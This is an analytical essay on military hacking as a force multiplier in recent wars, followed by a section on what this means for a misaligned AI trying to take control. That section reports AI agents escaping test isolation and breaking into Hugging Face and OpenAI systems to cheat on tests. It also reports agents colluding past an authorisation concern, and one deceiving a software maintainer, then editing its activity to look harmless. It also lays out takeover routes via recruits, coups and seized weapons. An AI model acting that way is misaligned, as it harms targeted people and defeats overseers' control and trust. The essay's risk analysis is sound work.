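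Caine did not say how long before the bombing the first movers acted. Starting early gives an attacker more time to deal with failures, but an hour-long radar outage also alerts the network's operators. The timing also had to be flexible because, Caine said, the strike depended on a "trigger event" that Israel carried out with help from American intelligence. This was presumably the attack on Khamenei's compound, which the allies had moved to Saturday morning to catch him there. If the cyber operations were rescheduled with it, that would weaken Kostyuk and Gartzke's argument that hacking is too hard to schedule alongside an offensive. The slow work would have come earlier, during what Caine described as months and in some cases years of planning.

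His claim that Iran could not "see, coordinate, or respond effectively" is harder to accept as stated. In the same briefing he reported that American and allied defences had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles. Missile crews can fire on standing orders without talking to headquarters, so Iran's communications may still have been badly damaged. But the cyber operations did not prevent a large response, and nobody has published evidence of how much better organised it would have been without them.

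Other things were disrupting Iran's communications at the same time. Bombs were hitting its command posts, and CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* cites reports that strikes had damaged fibre-optic cables. The Iranian government itself then cut off most of the country's internet access.

### Khamenei's guards and the prayer app

According to the Financial Times report that Uren summarises, someone disrupted mobile service near Khamenei's compound to stop warnings from reaching his guards. At the time, Israel was using traffic cameras and hacked phone networks to confirm that his meeting would go ahead. Hacking is a plausible method for the disruption, since the attackers were already deep inside the phone networks and an intruder who controls a phone company's systems can switch off chosen masts.

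The attackers had to wait until late to disrupt the phone networks, because the networks were helping them track officials on their way to the meeting. An early shutdown would have deprived them of that information and might have alarmed the guards. Khamenei had bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach, but a warning could save him only if it came early enough for him to get inside one. The guards may also have had radios or landlines to warn him with. The disruption could therefore have decided whether Khamenei survived, or made no difference.

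Hackers sent the messages through BadeSaba, the prayer-time app, which had more than five million downloads. Whoever controls an app's notification system can usually send a message to every phone that has the app installed. After the first message that help had arrived, others urged soldiers to lay down their weapons or join "the forces of liberation", and promised amnesty to those who helped protect the nation. Hackers also put anti-government messages on the front page of IRNA, the state news agency. Some reports attributed the app hack to Israel, which did not confirm it.

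CSIS treats such operations as a sign that cyberspace is no longer "solely an enabler". But the messages relied on the air strikes, without which a notification that help had arrived would have looked like a prank. Neither Uren nor CSIS gives evidence that any soldier surrendered because of the messages.

The app may have been more useful before the war. Hamid Kashfi, a specialist on Iranian hacking, pointed out that it asks for each user's location, presumably to calculate prayer times. Uren thinks the location data was the main reason for hacking it. Many of its users were probably government supporters, which would have made their locations especially valuable. Sending the messages revealed the intrusion, so the hackers must have thought their access had served its purpose or would soon end.

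### The four-hour argument

About four hours after the attack began, Iran cut itself off from most of the internet. CSIS put connectivity at 4% of normal. Uren argues that cyber dominance is most useful in the first hours. His argument combines two separate effects. Bombs disrupt the routines that surveillance depends on, and a shutdown cuts the connections. He also suggests that successful hacking may provoke the shutdown.

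The evidence for this last step is mixed. Iran cited cyberattacks as a reason for its internet shutdown in June 2025. But it also cut access during protests in January 2026, and CSIS sees the wartime blackout largely as an escalation of that January shutdown.

The cause of an internet shutdown matters to an attacker deciding whether to do something conspicuous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret access to phones and cameras is worth 10 units an hour, and that Iran would leave the internet on for 24 hours if it noticed no hacking but only four if it did. Sending messages through a prayer app would then lose the attackers 20 hours of surveillance, or 200 units. If Iran would shut down the internet after four hours in any case, the messages would lose them nothing, and they should use whatever access they have before the shutdown. Iran in 2026 looks closer to the second case.

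Caine's briefing does not necessarily contradict the idea of a four-hour window. About 57 hours into the war, and more than two days after the shutdown, he said the two commands had "continuously layered effects" to confuse the enemy. RUSI took this as a possible sign that cyber operations can sustain a campaign as well as open it. But 57 hours is only how long the war had lasted when Caine spoke, and continuous activity does not show that the operations kept succeeding. He was also describing space operations, which may include jamming that no internet shutdown could stop.

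Later official statements are good evidence that cyber operations continued well after the first hours of the war, but they also do not show what those operations achieved. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing two months into the war, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), Senator Jack Reed said that Cyber Command was still "deeply engaged" in the conflict. He credited cyber and special operations forces together with enabling combat, information warfare and intelligence support, including for the rescue of an F-15 crew shot down over Iran that month. In June, Cyber Command published Rudd's statement that it was supporting current operations.

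More than a month after Caine said that Iran could not see or respond effectively, someone in Iran shot down an American F-15. The loss shows that the opening attack had not made the sky permanently safe, but it does not show that the air defence network had recovered, since a missile crew with its own sensor may not need the network. Caine had claimed only "local air superiority", which he attributed to the combined effect of all the strikes.

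Uren's four hours is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the allies kept their full advantage in surprise and surveillance, but hacking could help them for longer. In June 2025, Cyber Command disrupted an Iranian military system while the country's internet traffic was still far below normal. The 4% of connectivity that remained in 2026 may also have served official users whom the attackers most wanted to watch.

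### Iran's retaliation

Shutting down the internet also makes it harder for a country's own hackers to strike back. CSIS expected Iran's state groups to be less active than sympathisers working from abroad. Israel tried to weaken the state groups further by bombing, and said on 4 March that it had hit a Tehran compound containing the Revolutionary Guards' cyber headquarters. RUSI found it unclear how much the bombing had reduced the groups' ability to operate.

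The first reported attacks were modest. Jordan said it had stopped an Iranian cyberattack on its wheat storage systems, though CSIS reports that groups linked to Iran significantly disrupted fuel distribution there. Pro-Iranian groups claimed attacks on Israeli banking sites, a Qatari ministry and Kuwait's airport, but most of these claims had no other source. In an assessment from the first day of the war, the US government considered website defacements and denial-of-service attacks the most immediate concern.

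In the first days of the war, CSIS expected more serious attacks to follow. It considered American banks, water utilities and transport attractive targets, partly because many rely on outdated control systems. The forecast was plausible because Iran had done serious damage abroad before. RUSI lists attacks that wiped data at the Las Vegas Sands casino company in 2014 and on Albanian government systems in 2022.

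## Does the record show that cyber works best as a force multiplier?

Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said at a committee hearing in April 2026 that recent operations in Iran and Venezuela had illustrated the potential of cyber capabilities as "a force multiplier unlike any other". Many analysts who expect less of hacking also think it works best in support of physical force. They believe both that a cyber operation improves the result of a physical attack and that hacking achieves more in this role than alone. The evidence that hacking helps attacks is fairly good, but it does little to establish whether this is the best use of hacking.

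### How much a multiplier adds

As an invented example, suppose eight aircraft raid a defended target and each has a 10% chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the chance that all eight return is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Suppose also that jamming would cut each aircraft's risk to 3%, and that a cyber operation would remove a third of whatever risk remained.

| Support for the raid | Risk to each aircraft | Chance that all eight return |
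|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 43% |
| Cyber operation only | 6.7% | 58% |
| Jamming only | 3% | 78% |
| Jamming and cyber operation | 2% | 85% |

Jamming alone would have raised the chance of a raid without losses from 43% to 78%, and jamming and hacking together raised it to 85%. An official could truthfully say that the two together added 42 points, but the hack added only 7 points to what jamming would have achieved alone. Without jamming, the same hack would have added 15 points. Hacking therefore protects aircraft most when the attacker has few other ways to protect them. The raids with the most public evidence of hacking were carried out by the United States, which has stealth bombers, decoys and powerful jammers, so hacking probably added little to their safety.

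The benefit also depends on the size of the force. On average, the hack saves

N × (r₁ − r₂)

aircraft, where N is the number of aircraft and r₁ and r₂ are the risks to each one without and with the hack. With jamming already in place, that is 8 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.08, or one aircraft in every 12 or 13 raids. For 80 aircraft it would be 0.8. For none it is zero, because a gap in an air defence network is useless to someone with nothing to send through it, as a misaligned AI without forces of its own would be.

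A multiplier has no effect without a force to multiply, but this limit applies only to hacking that supports an attack. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges without any aircraft, and a spy can copy a weapon design without an army. The multiplier model defines what it means to multiply force, but it is not evidence that this is the best use of hacking.

### The cases compared

The contributions in this table are estimates from the published evidence, and some are little better than guesses.

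| Case | Purpose of the hacking | Who confirms it | Other means present | Opponent | Duration | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian reactor photographs, before the 2007 raid | Identify the target | Former Israeli officials, in outline | Satellite images | Weak: an unguarded computer | One theft, perhaps with later monitoring | Large |
| Syrian air defences, 2007 | Blind radars | Unnamed American sources | Jamming, low flying, perhaps a bombed radar | Moderate, but no missiles near the reactor | One night | Unknown, possibly none |
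| Georgian websites, 2008 | Silence the government | Security companies; state role unproven | Invasion, bombing, blockade | Weak | About two hours per flood, over several weeks | Almost none in battle |
| Islamic State command posts, 2017 | Make leaders reveal other posts | The coalition's commander | Air strikes, space capabilities | Weak | Under a week | Large |
| Viasat, 2022 | Cut communications | Viasat; military effect disputed | Jamming, invasion | Well prepared | Probably days | Small |
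| Iranian council's bunker, June 2025 | Locate leaders | Israeli and Iranian officials | Air strikes, perhaps street cameras | Weakened | Days | Large in finding the bunker, but no leader died |
| US strike on Iran, June 2025 | Interrupt air defence | Unnamed US officials | Stealth, decoys, jamming, earlier Israeli bombing | Weakened | Not published | Small |
| Caracas power and radars, January 2026 | Darken the city, blind radars | Unnamed US officials | Jamming, bombs, gunfire | Weak | Minutes to days, disputed | Small |
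| Search for Maduro, before the January 2026 raid | Locate him | The CIA's deputy director | Probably human sources | Weak | Probably months | Possibly large |
| Killing of Khamenei, February 2026 | Locate him, block warnings | Unnamed people who knew of the operation | A CIA human source | Moderate | Years of spying | Moderate |
| Opening of the 2026 war on Iran | Disrupt sensors and communications | General Caine | Space operations, bombing | Moderate | At least 57 hours, by Caine's account | Unknown |

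Hacking seems to have contributed most when attackers used it to find a target they might otherwise have missed. When they used it to blind or silence a defence, they also had jamming, bombs or stealth, which would probably have been enough on their own. The operation against Islamic State's command posts was unusual because it disrupted a network to find targets.

Most of these opponents were much weaker than their attackers and would probably have lost even without being hacked. Ukraine had the best-prepared defenders of the group, and Russia gained little from the Viasat hack relative to the effort. But one case is not enough to show that hacking fails against strong defences.

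### Which operations become public

The table contains only operations that someone chose to reveal or could not hide. General Rudd told the Senate committee that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024. He did not say how many supported physical attacks, and officials have described very few of them.

To see how much selective disclosure could mislead, suppose a military attempts 40 enabling operations and ten of them help. If officials reveal five of the successes and one of the failures, the public sees a success rate of 83%, when the true rate is 25%.

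Secrecy can also hide the best operations. A government has good reason not to disclose access that still works, so the successes it makes public may be those that relied on access it is willing to lose. This makes it hard to tell whether the public record, overall, makes hacking look more effective than it is.

The bias probably differs between countries. Much of the evidence about American hacking comes from the attackers, who tend to reveal successes, while much of the evidence about Russian hacking comes from Ukraine and the companies defending it. Bateman notes that Kyiv has reason to present an upbeat picture of the war, and that technology companies want their help to look successful. American hacking may therefore look more effective than Russian hacking partly because of who reports on it.

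### Gartzke's case for hacking as an adjunct

Erik Gartzke, Kostyuk's co-author, made the theoretical case for the force-multiplier view in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He argued that the damage from hacking is mostly temporary, because engineers restore the power or repair the network. Such a "soft kill" is useful only if the attacker does something lasting before the victim recovers.

Gartzke illustrates this by imagining that Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 had disabled American ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would then have started a war with the United States without doing much to weaken the American fleet. The attack would have made sense only if Japan had been ready to follow it with an invasion of the American mainland.

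A government might instead try to gain something by threatening a cyberattack. Gartzke explains why this is difficult by comparing hacking with stealth aircraft. The United States could reveal its stealth aircraft without making them much less useful, because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures. But a government that proves it can switch off another country's phone network also helps that country find and fix the weakness. If it offers no proof, the other country may think it is bluffing.

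Cyber coercion has a poor record. CSIS counted 113 cyber incidents that Russia started against its rivals between 2000 and 2020, and found that only one produced a political concession. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the data include espionage, in which the attacker demands nothing from the victim.

Gartzke predicted that hacking would mostly help strong states against weaker ones, because it needs force to follow it. The cases in the table fit his prediction. But the United States and Israel fought only weaker opponents in these years, so the cases would look much the same even if hacking worked equally well against strong ones.

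Gartzke's examples are less convincing than his argument. He calls Russia's war with Georgia perhaps the clearest case of combined cyber and conventional conflict, but the hacking there had little effect on the battle. Stuxnet broke equipment, but no attack followed. Gartzke argues that American military strength made Stuxnet more effective because Iran could not answer it with force. That is a good point, but it means that military force supported the hack, the reverse of what people usually mean by a force multiplier.

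### Planning hacking like any other weapon

Officials have a more practical case for combining hacking with force. Wicker said planners had included cyber effects from the beginning in the 2025 strike on Iran, the Caracas raid and the 2026 war. Defense One's *US military used new 'non-kinetic' cell to guide cyber ops* (2026) reports that the Joint Staff's new cell helped make hacking a prominent part of missions such as the capture of Maduro. A commander can want hacking in the plan without believing it will decide a raid, since a gain of 7 points may be well worth having if the access already exists.

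Hacking can also serve as a backup. RUSI suggests that the Americans might have prepared a cyberattack on Venezuela's power grid in case their preferred methods failed to disable the air defences completely. Such a backup may be worth preparing even if planners need it in only one raid out of twenty and it seems useless in the rest.

RUSI points out, however, that bombing infrastructure offers a certainty that is hard to achieve by hacking it. An attacker that uses a hack may also lose its access to the network. After Maduro's capture, Washington still had to deal with a government led by his vice president, and RUSI argues that access to Venezuelan networks might have been more valuable for monitoring what happened next than for the raid.

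Wicker's phrase "unlike any other" also overstates the evidence. Jamming is a force multiplier too, and in Ukraine it has almost certainly had more effect than hacking.

### Would it work against China?

In February 2026, before that year's war on Iran began, Lonergan warned against generalising from Iran and Venezuela to China. Lonergan, an adjunct fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told The Record she expected more operations like the 2025 strike and the Caracas raid. She welcomed this because it suggested the military no longer saw hacking as unique and dangerous.

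She has good reasons to be cautious about China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* describes China as a peer competitor in cyberspace. According to The Strategist's *Cyber isn't the whole story in Venezuela—but it's a key takeaway*, China and Russia have hardened their own systems against attacks of this kind. The Americans also chose when to start both operations, and each was over within hours. In a war over Taiwan, China might choose the date, and American hackers might have to keep up their attacks for months. Bateman doubts most militaries could do this, and suggests short waves of cyberattacks with pauses to rebuild.

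But Iran was not an easy target. One of The Record's sources grouped it with China, Russia and North Korea as countries whose systems are especially hard to penetrate.

Successful hacking could also help more against a stronger opponent. Suppose each of eight aircraft had a 30% chance of being lost to Chinese defences even with jamming, and a successful hack would cut this to 20%. The hack would save 0.8 aircraft on average, ten times as many as in the earlier example. But if it worked only one time in ten, its expected benefit would be the same 0.08 aircraft as before. Lonergan's warning therefore does not settle whether hacking would matter more or less against China. That depends on how much harder Chinese networks are to penetrate, which outsiders cannot measure.

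### Spying, and conflict short of war

Gartzke's argument that hacking does only temporary damage does not apply to espionage, because a victim cannot take back a stolen document. He considers spying by far the most compelling way the internet could transform political conflict. But he adds that using a secret may alert the victim, and that important facts can get lost among masses of trivial ones.

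Bateman lists three wartime uses for stolen information: tracking important targets in real time, checking what human sources report, and collecting large amounts of data that stay useful. The operation against Khamenei seems to have included the first two. In its commentary on the 2026 war, RUSI expected intelligence gathering to matter as much as disruption.

Espionage is a force multiplier when stolen information guides a missile, so people who regard spying as hacking's main contribution may not disagree with the force-multiplier view. But the information helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. Bateman warns that countries may collect more information than they can interpret, and he found that Russia's army gained little from its hackers' spying in 2022.

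Russia nevertheless moved further towards espionage, while recorded incidents in Ukraine rose from 1,350 in 2021 to nearly 6,000 in 2025, according to official figures in T4P's *Cyberspace as Another Front of War*. The move towards espionage suggests that Russia found spying more useful than destructive attacks, although Ukraine's defenders may also have made such attacks harder.

Other writers think that most of hacking's importance lies outside its effect on battles. *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, quotes Lucas Kello's argument that cyber weapons are expanding the range of harm "between the concepts of war and peace". Defense Priorities, an American think tank, similarly sees the main threat in surveillance, espionage, subversion, deception and disruption, which often take the place of armed conflict. States can steal secrets at any time, including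 during the long periods when they are not at war.

Most hacking probably happens outside war, but frequency is poor evidence of where it is most useful. Air force pilots also spend most of their flying hours in training. Comparing hacking's value in war and outside it would require deciding how many stolen aircraft designs are worth one bomber that returns safely, and nobody has a convincing way to do this. The record therefore cannot show that hacking in general works best as a force multiplier.

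The record better supports a narrower claim, that hacking which disables systems works best as a force multiplier. The disruption usually ends within hours or days, so an attacker can gain more from it when forces are ready to move. Russia, for example, is not known to have used the Kyivstar outage to advance anywhere.

### Do the statistics contradict the recent successes?

*Invisible Digital Front* found little connection between hacking and fighting, as did Kostyuk and Gartzke's study of rival states. Both studies looked for patterns across many incidents, none later than 2016. The recent American accounts of Iran and Venezuela, which seem to conflict with these findings, describe a few operations by one of the world's most capable cyber forces.

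In 2022 Kostyuk and Gartzke wrote that they would have changed their minds about Ukraine if cyber operations had misdirected enemy forces or immobilised equipment. If the officials who spoke to The Record are right, Cyber Command did something close to this in Iran in 2025. That is evidence that hacking can complement force, but one operation is not enough to show that it usually does.

Even a study of individual raids could give the wrong answer, because planners are likely to use hacking where they expect the most danger. Suppose that aircraft face a 4% risk over well-defended targets and a 1% risk elsewhere, and that hacking halves the risk. If planners use it only against the well-defended targets, the raids with hacking will lose 2% of their aircraft and the raids without it will lose 1%. Hacking would look harmful even though it halved losses over the well-defended targets.

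A fairer comparison would be between raids that had cyber support and raids for which planners had prepared a cyber operation but lost their access at the last moment, perhaps because of a routine software update, and went ahead anyway. These accidents have little to do with how dangerous a raid is, so the difference in losses would better measure what the hacking added. Cyber Command may have records of such cases but has not published any.

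## What an enabling role would require of a misaligned AI

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a capable one could take control of a country or of the whole world, and hacking plays a part in most of their accounts. The military record suggests a reason for doubt:

1. Hacking that disables systems brings large gains mainly when a force is ready to exploit the disruption.
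2. A misaligned AI would start without a force.
3. Skill at hacking alone would therefore not give it control.

The attack on Kyivstar supports the first premise, since Russia is not known to have gained any ground from it. But none of the attackers in the record tried to take over a country by hacking alone, so the record can't show how a much more capable hacker would do. The premise also leaves out theft, since stolen money and secrets can be valuable to someone without an army.

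The first premise also assumes that disruption is temporary. Russia's hackers ran short of prepared tools in 2022, but an AI that found new weaknesses quickly might not. If engineers need eight hours to restore a power grid and the attacker then needs two days to disable it again, the power is off about 14% of the time. If the attacker needs only two hours, it is off 80% of the time. Outages on that scale would be disastrous for the country, but they would not give the attacker control of it.

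The second premise is true of an AI that runs on a company's servers and controls nothing else, but less clearly true of one that an army already uses to fly drones. An AI that starts without an armed force might also acquire one later, and nothing in the argument rules this out.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that AIs could make up for having no bodies by being numerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power that trained it could then supply

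10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work. This is about 300 million years, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year. The US armed forces, including reserves, have less than a hundredth as many people. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would still be about 30 million.

But these copies would do office work rather than fight. They could earn money, do research and write persuasive messages, and Karnofsky's argument depends on their being able to turn this work into physical power.

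### What the human attackers needed

The successful operations in the record needed more than skilled hackers. The table gives an example of each requirement and a judgement of whether more capable AI would make it easier to meet.

| Need | Example | Would more capable AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained long before | Israel's years inside Tehran's traffic cameras | Yes, but agents have not shown that they can stay hidden for years |
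| Knowledge of the target | American intelligence on where Maduro was | Yes, if the information is on a network |
| Timing matched to a force | The loss of phone service near Khamenei's compound just before the strike | Yes, if there is a force |
| A force willing to act | The helicopter crews and special forces in Caracas | Only indirectly |
| Means to hold the result | US-backed ground troops in Shaddadi | Very little without people or robots |

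The need for a willing force and the need to hold the result limit what better hacking alone could achieve. In an invented example, a plan has a 5% chance of getting the access, knowledge and timing right. If that works, it has a 5% chance of finding a willing force, and then a 10% chance of holding the result. The plan succeeds 0.025% of the time. Perfect hacking would make the first step certain, but the plan would still succeed only 0.5% of the time. If the hacker could also seize weapons, and so raise the chance of having a force to 50%, the plan would succeed 5% of the time. The sceptical argument therefore depends mostly on whether an AI could use its skills to get a force.

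### Access, knowledge and timing

In July 2026 AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing them on 898 hacking exercises that had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. Once inside Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of its servers, and they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

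The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to seize power, and the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The incident is strong evidence that agents can gain access to well-run networks without a person directing them, but it provides little evidence about what they would do if they had a larger aim.

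The incident is also weak evidence that the agents can stay hidden. On 4 July their heavy activity caused an outage at OpenAI. They rebuilt their message board by 8 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. One of its teams had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the managers who handled the outage had not understood how important those messages were. Volt Typhoon, by comparison, kept its access to some American networks for at least five years. The agents had little reason to prepare for a stay that long, since they were only trying to finish their exercises.

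Some break-ins required little skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations had not noticed. Governments are vulnerable too. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that Australia was investigating an OpenAI agent that had read nonpublic files and written other files to an internal government server.

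People helped make these incidents possible. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that both companies had relaxed the models' safeguards for testing, and that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. These conditions are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from every AI in ordinary use, but they don't show that a misaligned AI would lack access, because human hackers also depend on other people's mistakes.

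Breaking into a company's computers is easier than controlling its machinery. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could not complete the test. By mid-May, a Mythos model had completed it in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Given such fast progress, it is unwise to assume that control systems are too obscure for AI. But an attacker who wanted to paralyse a whole society would still have to master many different control systems at once.

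AI would probably help more with learning about the target, because it could sort through far more stolen information than people can. But it cannot steal information that is not on a network, and even in Tehran the attackers also relied on a human source.

Agents could also save much of the time that armies spend getting permission, a step that slowed the 2017 operation against Islamic State's command posts. At Hugging Face, one agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, and they waited. But the agents did not always coordinate this well, and one complained that another's constant updates were blocking its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

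### People who are deceived or paid

The simplest way for an AI to act in the physical world is to get people to act for it. Karnofsky suggests it could recruit helpers by deceiving or blackmailing them, offering them ways to make money, or promising them better treatment if AIs end up in charge.

In July 2026 an agent tried to manipulate people during one of AISI's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it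 in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, disabled the developers' safety filters and left out any instruction not to manipulate people. Although it could not say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The incident shows that an agent may turn to deception when that seems useful for its task, but not that the deception would work. AISI did think, however, that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

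The volunteers who attacked Georgian websites in 2008 only had to run a program at home. A misaligned AI could probably recruit people in the same way for other small tasks that carry little personal risk, such as spending a few minutes approving a piece of code. It would find it much harder to recruit an army, because fighting for a stranger on the internet could get the recruits killed.

An army of paid recruits would also be hard to keep secret. If each recruit had a 2% chance of going to the police in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that nobody did so would be 82% with ten recruits and 13% with a hundred. Paying them more might keep them quiet, but large payments to many people also attract attention.

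This problem is smaller if the recruits don't know whom they are working for, because they would have little to report. Karnofsky imagines people renting property and servers that would officially belong to them, so the authorities might see only a firm that trades on financial markets. Deceived helpers are therefore a plausible source of money, computers and errands, but a poor source of armed force, since people who think they work for a trading firm will not attack a government building.

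### A faction that wants power

A group that already has soldiers would be more useful to an AI than strangers it had to recruit. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Coups often succeed by convincing potential opponents that they have already lost, and a hacker with access to the army's communications could spread that impression. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI hacking reduces the number of people a coup needs, because a small group would not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt the right systems at the right moment. The disruption would be useless without troops who move during it, so it is an enabling operation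 in much the same sense as blinding a radar before a raid.

The greatest obstacle is that soldiers in established democracies are loyal to their country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be too, which is why they rarely attempt coups. A telephone call to another base may expose a false message that the coup has succeeded. Officers would also have the recruits' problem with secrecy, because they would face prison or worse if one of them talked.

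If the coup worked, it would put people in power, not the AI. Forethought is mainly concerned about a leader who uses obedient AI to seize power, but it also considers plotters who rely on an AI that only pretends to share their aims. They might seize power and then lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI Enabled Coups*, a LessWrong forum discussion, thinks this is likely because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

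This seems right if AI has replaced most of the soldiers and officials. With today's armies, the plotters would still have human troops and could switch the AI off once they no longer needed it. An AI would also have to hide its aims from the people working with it most closely, because plotters are less likely to use an obviously misaligned system.

### A state that relies on AI

An AI would not have to win soldiers over if their government had already given it a part in commanding them. Forethought describes an army in which most officers take advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack that system so that it tells all the officers at once that a coup has broad support. A misaligned adviser could send the same message without being hacked.

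In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the United States and China are so afraid of falling behind each other that they let AI systems build huge numbers of robots. This gives the AIs an army without their having to seize one, and they turn on people only once the robots can run the economy alone.

Armed forces are still far from this, but they already use AI in combat. The best-known system is Maven, supplied by the American company Palantir, which helps the US military find and select targets. In November 2026 Newsweek reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that year's war on Iran. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

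Claude's role became controversial after a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

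A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. At that speed, how much a human decision means depends on how many officers share the work and how much they check. If they usually accept what the software proposes, an AI could influence whom the army attacks without controlling any weapons. It still could not make the army do something its officers would recognise as absurd, such as bombing their own headquarters.

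The US Army also uses agents on its own networks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes a task force that Army Cyber Command set up in April with nearly a dozen people. The task force has planned a defensive team made up entirely of agents. The agents train in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, and people check their work and retrain them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none of the agents had "strayed to this point".

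Eubank also said that the command wanted to reduce the agents' restrictions step by step as they learned. This approach works if good behaviour now predicts good behaviour later, but a misaligned AI might behave well to get the restrictions removed. Karnofsky expects AIs in that position to wait for a good opportunity, just as people planning a revolution usually avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

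He also predicts that scattered incidents would not stop the world from using AI. The Army's experience so far supports this prediction. Its command expanded the agents' work a few months after the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials argued that the technology was too powerful to set aside while adversaries were using it. The Pentagon is going further with drones. DefenseScoop reports that an internal memo of 30 November calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the Pentagon's drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027.

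Armies do not yet depend on these uses of AI. An army that lost its AI tomorrow would choose targets more slowly and defend its networks less well, but it would still have its soldiers, weapons and officers. As long as that is true, a government that catches an AI misbehaving can switch it off and still fight. The danger grows if the army forgets how to work without AI, or if switching it off during a war would mean losing.

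Governments could also use several AI systems from different companies, so that one could expose another. Karnofsky doubts that this would help if the AIs cooperated against people. The Hugging Face incident partly supports his doubt, because agents with different tasks divided up the work and some took on goals others suggested. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. However, most of the agents were copies of a single model, so the incident is weak evidence that systems from rival companies would do the same.

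### Robots and autonomous weapons

The best objection to the sceptical argument is that hacking could give the attacker a force of its own, rather than only multiplying someone else's. If weapons are controlled over a network, an intruder might be able to take control of them.

Taking over an army is much harder than disabling part of one. American hackers reportedly needed to disrupt only one point in a network to interrupt Iran's air defences in 2025. A hacker trying to seize a large force would have to get into many kinds of weapon at about the same time and stop their crews from taking them back. If the hacker had an independent 20% chance of seizing each of five kinds, the chance of seizing all five would be only 0.03%, but it would be 20% if they all ran software with the same flaw.

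Forethought thinks shared flaws are likely if one company's AI designs most of an army's weapons and reuses software to save time. It recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before deploying such weapons, and ensure that no single person can command enough of them to stage a coup. These measures would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to seize an army, whether it hacked the weapons or had helped to design them.

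Forethought judged in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. Drones have since filled the front in Ukraine, but most still need people to launch them, charge their batteries and attach their explosives. Many are also hard to hack remotely. A hacker on another continent could not tap into the cable that controls a fibre-optic drone, though he might tamper with its software before it left the factory.

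Robots also break down. If 5% of the working robots in a captured force failed each day and nobody repaired them, only 21% would still work after a month. A coup might be over by then, since a few hours can be enough to seize a capital. Holding a country for years would require spare parts, fuel, electricity, and people or other robots to do the repairs.

An AI might instead try to build its own force. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article from AI Frontiers, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If so, the AI would be short of robots rather than software to control them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. But it adds that robots need much more technical progress to match people at every task. A robot army would also still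 need factories, mines and power stations, even if robots were cheap.

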